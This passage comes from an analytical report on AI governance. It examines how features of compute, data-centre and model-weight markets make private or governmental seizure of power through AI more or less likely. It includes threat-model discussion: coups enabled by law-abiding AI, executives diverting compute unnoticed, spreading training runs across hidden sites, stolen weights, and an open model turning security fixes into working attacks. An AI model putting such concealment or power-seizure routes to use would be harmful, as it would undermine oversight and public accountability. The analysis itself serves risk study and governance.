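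Requiring AI to obey the law also has drawbacks. Filan pointed out that American independence was illegal, and that an army of strictly law-abiding robots might have prevented it. Davidson had no firm answer, but raised the possibility of having AI predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith.

Some safeguards against companies could make it easier for the government to stage a coup. Forethought therefore opposes merging frontier developers into a single national project unless other dangers require it. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed national project might still be safer than the present arrangement, which does so little to restrain companies, but he would prefer several regulated developers.

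A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought thinks they would still help, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. It also sees some value in contracts, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. In a later dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead. Such terms will restrain a government only if the other capable suppliers insist on them too.

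## Which features of these markets make private control more or less likely?

Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can regulate AI more easily through compute than through data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power, and excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and know how fast each one is. A few companies dominate the supply, so regulators have few to deal with.

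The traits that make compute easier to regulate also help private holders control it. A cloud provider can cut off a customer as easily as a regulator could order it to. A lender accepts chips as collateral partly because it can count and price them. Someone who wants influence over AI without holding public office has only a few companies to persuade, buy or threaten. Detectability helps private holders least because it exposes hidden clusters, although rivals can use satellite images to work out who is short of capacity.

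How far these traits favour private control depends on the market, and several of its features are changing quickly.

### Fixed costs and minimum scale

High fixed costs make private control more likely because they limit the number of owners, so a developer has few alternatives if one refuses to serve it. The Abilene campus, for example, cost $31.2 billion, which very few companies could pay.

Useful work can start at a much smaller scale. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the American start-up Arcee AI trained an open model with about 400 billion parameters on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 33 days. This cost about $20 million, less than a thousandth of the price of Abilene. The model almost matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one test of AI agents but scored 13 percentage points lower on difficult science questions. Arcee spent about half of the venture capital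 it had raised, so it could not have afforded many failures.

Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how many operations it took to train some of the models it scores.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
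| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 far outscored GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within about a point of Grok 4 five months after Grok 4's release, with less than a hundredth of the training compute. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and none of the figures include experiments before the final training run. The later developers may also have saved compute by learning from the leaders' published methods or from their models' answers.

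In December 2025, the largest data centre, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). At that rate, 1% of the site's compute would have been enough to train DeepSeek-V3.2 in a month. An executive might divert that much without most employees noticing.

More efficient training methods therefore reduce the compute someone needs to reproduce an ability that others already have. They help much less if that person wants to be ahead of everyone else, because the owner of the whole site can use the same methods with a hundred times as much compute. Better software has a similar effect. In the latest round of MLPerf, an industry speed test, Nvidia's systems trained models 20% to 85% faster than before on unchanged hardware, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf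 Training v6.1*. The same run would need 17% to 46% less chip time, whoever owned the chips.

Running the best open models now takes more hardware than it used to. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (Scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, as by far the largest open-weight model. At one byte per parameter, it needs 35 H100s just to hold the weights, which means five standard servers costing about $1 million in total. Most individuals could not afford that, but a company or a well-funded criminal group easily could.

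Public computing can make small developers less dependent on private owners. Garrido-Merchán mentions BigScience, a research collaboration that trained an open language model on publicly funded supercomputers, but lists a shortage of compute among the main limits on such projects.

### Scarcity

When chips are scarce, their holders can choose among customers, and a tenant that loses its capacity has nowhere else to rent it. But a holder may choose to help a small competitor. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Nvidia chips to Reflection, an American start-up that develops open models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $800 million in Reflection. If Reflection succeeds and publishes its weights, SpaceX and Nvidia will have used their position in the chip market to spread capable AI more widely.

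A long shortage also encourages buyers to find other suppliers. US export controls cut Chinese developers off from Nvidia's best chips, and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, responded by training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the model beat GPT-5.5 on two programming tests but fell well behind on some others. This alternative took several years to develop and depended on a large domestic chip industry, so it is little help to a developer that needs replacement chips within months.

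### Time to build and to get power

The longer it takes to replace a data centre, the more a landlord can demand for not ending the lease. Getting power is often the slowest part. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that American grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more. Utilities also hesitate to sign very large contracts with young companies that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI thinks this is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on bigger partners to build for them.

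xAI avoided most of this delay at Colossus 1. SpaceX told investors that the site took only 122 days to build, according to 卜, in *SpaceX"出租算力之谜"有了解释*. It relied at first on generators outside the grid. SpaceXAI is now building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its growing stock of chips fully online, as Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports.

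A private power supply lets a developer build its own site sooner, which makes it harder for a landlord or utility to pressure the developer. It also removes an outside party that could cut the electricity if the developer did something dangerous. A developer could instead accept more outside control in exchange for a faster grid connection. Epoch AI cites a study that found the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if they agreed to reduce their use for about 22 hours a year.

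### Short chip life

The world's compute is growing so fast that if someone hoards chips and then stops buying more, their share of it halves about every nine months.

The need to keep replacing chips makes it hard to stay dominant without buying again from the chip suppliers, which strengthens Nvidia and TSMC. It also favours whoever holds the building and the grid connection, because these outlast several generations of chips. A tenant can install new chips on the same site, but it would lose the power supply if it moved.

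Old chips can still be valuable in a shortage, as the rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests. As a hoard of chips ages, its share of total compute falls, but it can still run as many copies of a model as before. That may be enough for someone who wants to attack computer networks rather than outgrow rival developers.

### Vertical integration

A company that owns its chips, data centres and models depends on fewer outsiders. This protects it from hold-up, but also means that fewer people outside the company could refuse to help its leaders. Google is the clearest example. In the same MLPerf round, it trained models on 8,192 of its own chips, while Nvidia's largest entry used 10,240, so Google has a realistic alternative to Nvidia at large scale.

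A vertically integrated company may still rent its compute to others. SpaceX controls data centres, chips and an AI developer, and is building a power plant, but it rents a large part of its capacity to competitors.

### Colossus 1 and interchangeable compute

If one provider's chips were as good as another's, a customer could leave as soon as its provider made unreasonable demands. Colossus 1 is a useful test case because its owner reportedly found the site hard to use for its planned work.

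*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the deal, which relies on unnamed sources. SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on three campuses connected as one cluster, but Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the other two, and SpaceX found the connection too slow. Colossus 1 also had old networking equipment and a mixture of chips that did not match the newer sites, which mostly use Nvidia's Blackwell generation. SpaceX decided the site was worth more as a rental.

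In ordinary large-scale training, each chip processes a share of the data and all the chips combine their results before the next step, so faster chips have to wait for the slowest. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 much faster GB200s. xAI reportedly got only 11% of its chips' theoretical speed, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

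The mixture of chips probably explains only part of this. The site's 220,000 chips are equivalent to about 300,000 H100s at full speed. If every chip had to work at the pace of an H100, the site would still deliver almost three-quarters of its full speed. That would reduce a normal 40% to about 29%, which leaves a large gap. According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg also mentioned some older, slower chips, but SpaceX could have left these out of a training run.

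The capacity of the old network and the software that coordinated the chips were more likely causes than distance alone. A signal takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fibre, and Epoch AI's design for training across 23 sites allows 250 milliseconds for each exchange of results.

SpaceX also had less need for the site than it had expected. Downloads of its Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*. A controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure, but SpaceX still had a commercial reason to rent out chips Grok was not using.

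Anthropic could use the site because it needed chips for inference. Each server or small group of servers can answer requests without waiting for the rest, so a mixture of chips matters much less than it does in training. Compute is therefore more interchangeable for inference, and a tenant that mainly serves customers can move to a wider range of sites. A landlord has more power over a tenant in the middle of a training run. Someone who has stolen weights can also run the model on almost any modern AI chips with enough memory.

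Other companies have had more success with mixed hardware. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes a Meta cluster in Ohio that spans several buildings and will combine three generations of Nvidia chips. Meta has already trained models on the cluster's first stage, but may not have mixed generations in a single run. Colossus 2 also combines two kinds of Blackwell chip. Good networks and software can make different chips easier to combine, so a developer that invests in them depends less on any one provider.

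### Training across many sites

Leading developers already train models in more than one data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples and predicts that power shortages will make the practice more common. Microsoft has built a network between its AI data centres for this purpose, with a capacity of up to 400 terabits a second, according to a company statement quoted by Lockwood.

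Epoch AI modelled a much larger version, a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, and add at most five days to a 100-day run. No single site would be indispensable, but the developer would still need all the chips.

The DiLoCo technique reduces the need for a special network. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps, and the sites then combine their changes. Google DeepMind's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), lets the sites work at different speeds. Its researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the result matched training in one data centre, and the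 method allows different generations of chips. The method might have helped with both problems at Colossus 1, but a 12-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards.

Earlier versions of DiLoCo became less efficient as more sites took part. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase costs as much, the compute needed for *n* sites, relative to one, is

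1.5^(log₈ *n*).

Training across 100 sites takes about 2.5 times as many chips as training at one site, so 100,000 chips hidden in a hundred ordinary buildings would do the same training as about 41,000 in one place. This is a rough extrapolation, and newer methods may do better. Still, spreading out a training run mainly makes the chips easier to hide or to rent from several providers, and it tends to increase the number needed.

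Small owners can also pool their chips over the internet to train models. The largest pooled training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of leading companies' biggest runs. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade. A volunteer network as fast as the protein-simulation project Folding@home at its peak could train a GPT-4-scale model in about 100 days. Pooling would therefore weaken big companies' control of older capabilities but leave their lead at the frontier mostly intact.

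Companies that already own many data centres may benefit most from distributed training. Google hopes to use it to train models on idle chips across its global network, according to *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026). Google would then have more usable compute without buying more chips.

### Need for outside capital

Investors and lenders can demand information, board seats or a veto in exchange for money, which should make it harder for one person to control a company. Founders with super-voting shares can avoid much of this constraint. A company that raises money from a supplier depends on it for both funding and products. Reflection, for example, rents chips made by its investor Nvidia.

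The need for capital can also give more companies access to compute. As SpaceX prepared to go public, its leases to Anthropic and Google were worth about $26 billion a year and were central to its case for a valuation of about $2 trillion. Cancelling them to keep the chips for Grok would have hurt the share sale. This restraint weakens once a company has raised the money, although SpaceX still has to pay for further expansion.

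Epoch AI estimates that expansion already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so even the richest companies may come to need more outside money. If their lenders and shareholders became more cautious, these companies would have to expand more slowly or rent out more of what they own.

### Speed of imitation

A developer cannot keep an ability to itself for long if others can quickly reproduce it. Estimates of how far open models are behind closed ones depend on the tests:

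| Measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The last two estimates come from *How far behind are open models?*, which found that the gap was smallest in January 2025. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well models perform on new problems. But all four estimates compare open models with closed models that testers could use, so they understate a company's lead if its best model is still secret.

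Once an open model catches up with the best closed models, anyone with enough chips to run it can get the same abilities without training or stealing a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models.

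Fast imitation weakens control through model weights but makes compute more important, because whoever has the most chips can run the most copies. Imitation offers little protection against a plan that takes only a few weeks. It may also slow if leading developers stop releasing their best models, because imitators will then be unable to learn from those models' answers.

### Mobility of staff

Employees who can easily find another job are freer to defy their employer, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023. Those who leave also take their knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

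Mobility can also concentrate talent where the chips are, because a rich owner can use its chips to attract people who might otherwise have worked for a competitor or a public body. When Mark Zuckerberg recruited researchers for Meta's new AI laboratory in 2025, he offered them very high pay and promised that the laboratory would have some of the most compute in the industry. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the gap in compute between universities and companies is one reason why many AI professors have moved to companies. The evidence for either effect is mostly anecdotal.

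### The features compared

In this table, "raises" means a feature makes it more likely that a few private people will control the asset. "Ambiguous" means the feature strengthens some private holders but weakens others.

| Feature | Compute | Data centres | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fixed costs | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Cheaper training | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Lowers |
| Scarce chips | Raises | Raises | Ambiguous |
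| Slow building and power connections | Raises | Raises | Ambiguous |
| Short chip life | Ambiguous | Raises | Ambiguous |
| Vertical integration | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Interchangeable compute | Lowers | Lowers | Ambiguous |
| Training across many sites | Ambiguous | Lowers | Ambiguous |
| Need for outside capital | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Fast imitation | Raises | Raises | Lowers |
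| Mobile staff | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Lowers |

Many entries for model weights are ambiguous because the same feature can affect an owner and a thief differently. When chips are scarce, for example, a stolen copy is harder to use, but an owner who has to rent chips is also in a weaker position.

Suppose a developer rents a quarter of its compute from each of four providers. It can use any provider's chips equally well, and each provider must give two years' notice before ending a contract. If the developer needs nine months to replace a provider, it can do so long before the contract ends, so no provider can credibly threaten it with a loss of capacity.

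In a second market, a similar developer rents all its compute from a single provider that can stop supplying it with 90 days' notice. If that happened, the developer would have to build its own data centre, which would take 16 months at the pace of Abilene's first building. After the notice period, it would have no compute for 13 months and would lose $65 billion in revenue, if it survived that long. To avoid this, it would probably accept almost any demand from the provider, including one about how its models behave. The provider would be more careful if it had no other customer of that size.

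The first market has its own weaknesses. If all four providers buy from Nvidia, a delay there would affect them all. Long contracts protect the existing developer but could leave no capacity for a new one. Keeping the developer's weights on four companies' servers would also give thieves more places to try. If the developer's chief executive began to misuse a model, no single provider could stop it by closing an account, whereas the provider in the second market could.

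The second market would also be easier for a regulator to supervise, because the regulator could reach every developer through one company. Anyone who gained control of that company could reach them too.
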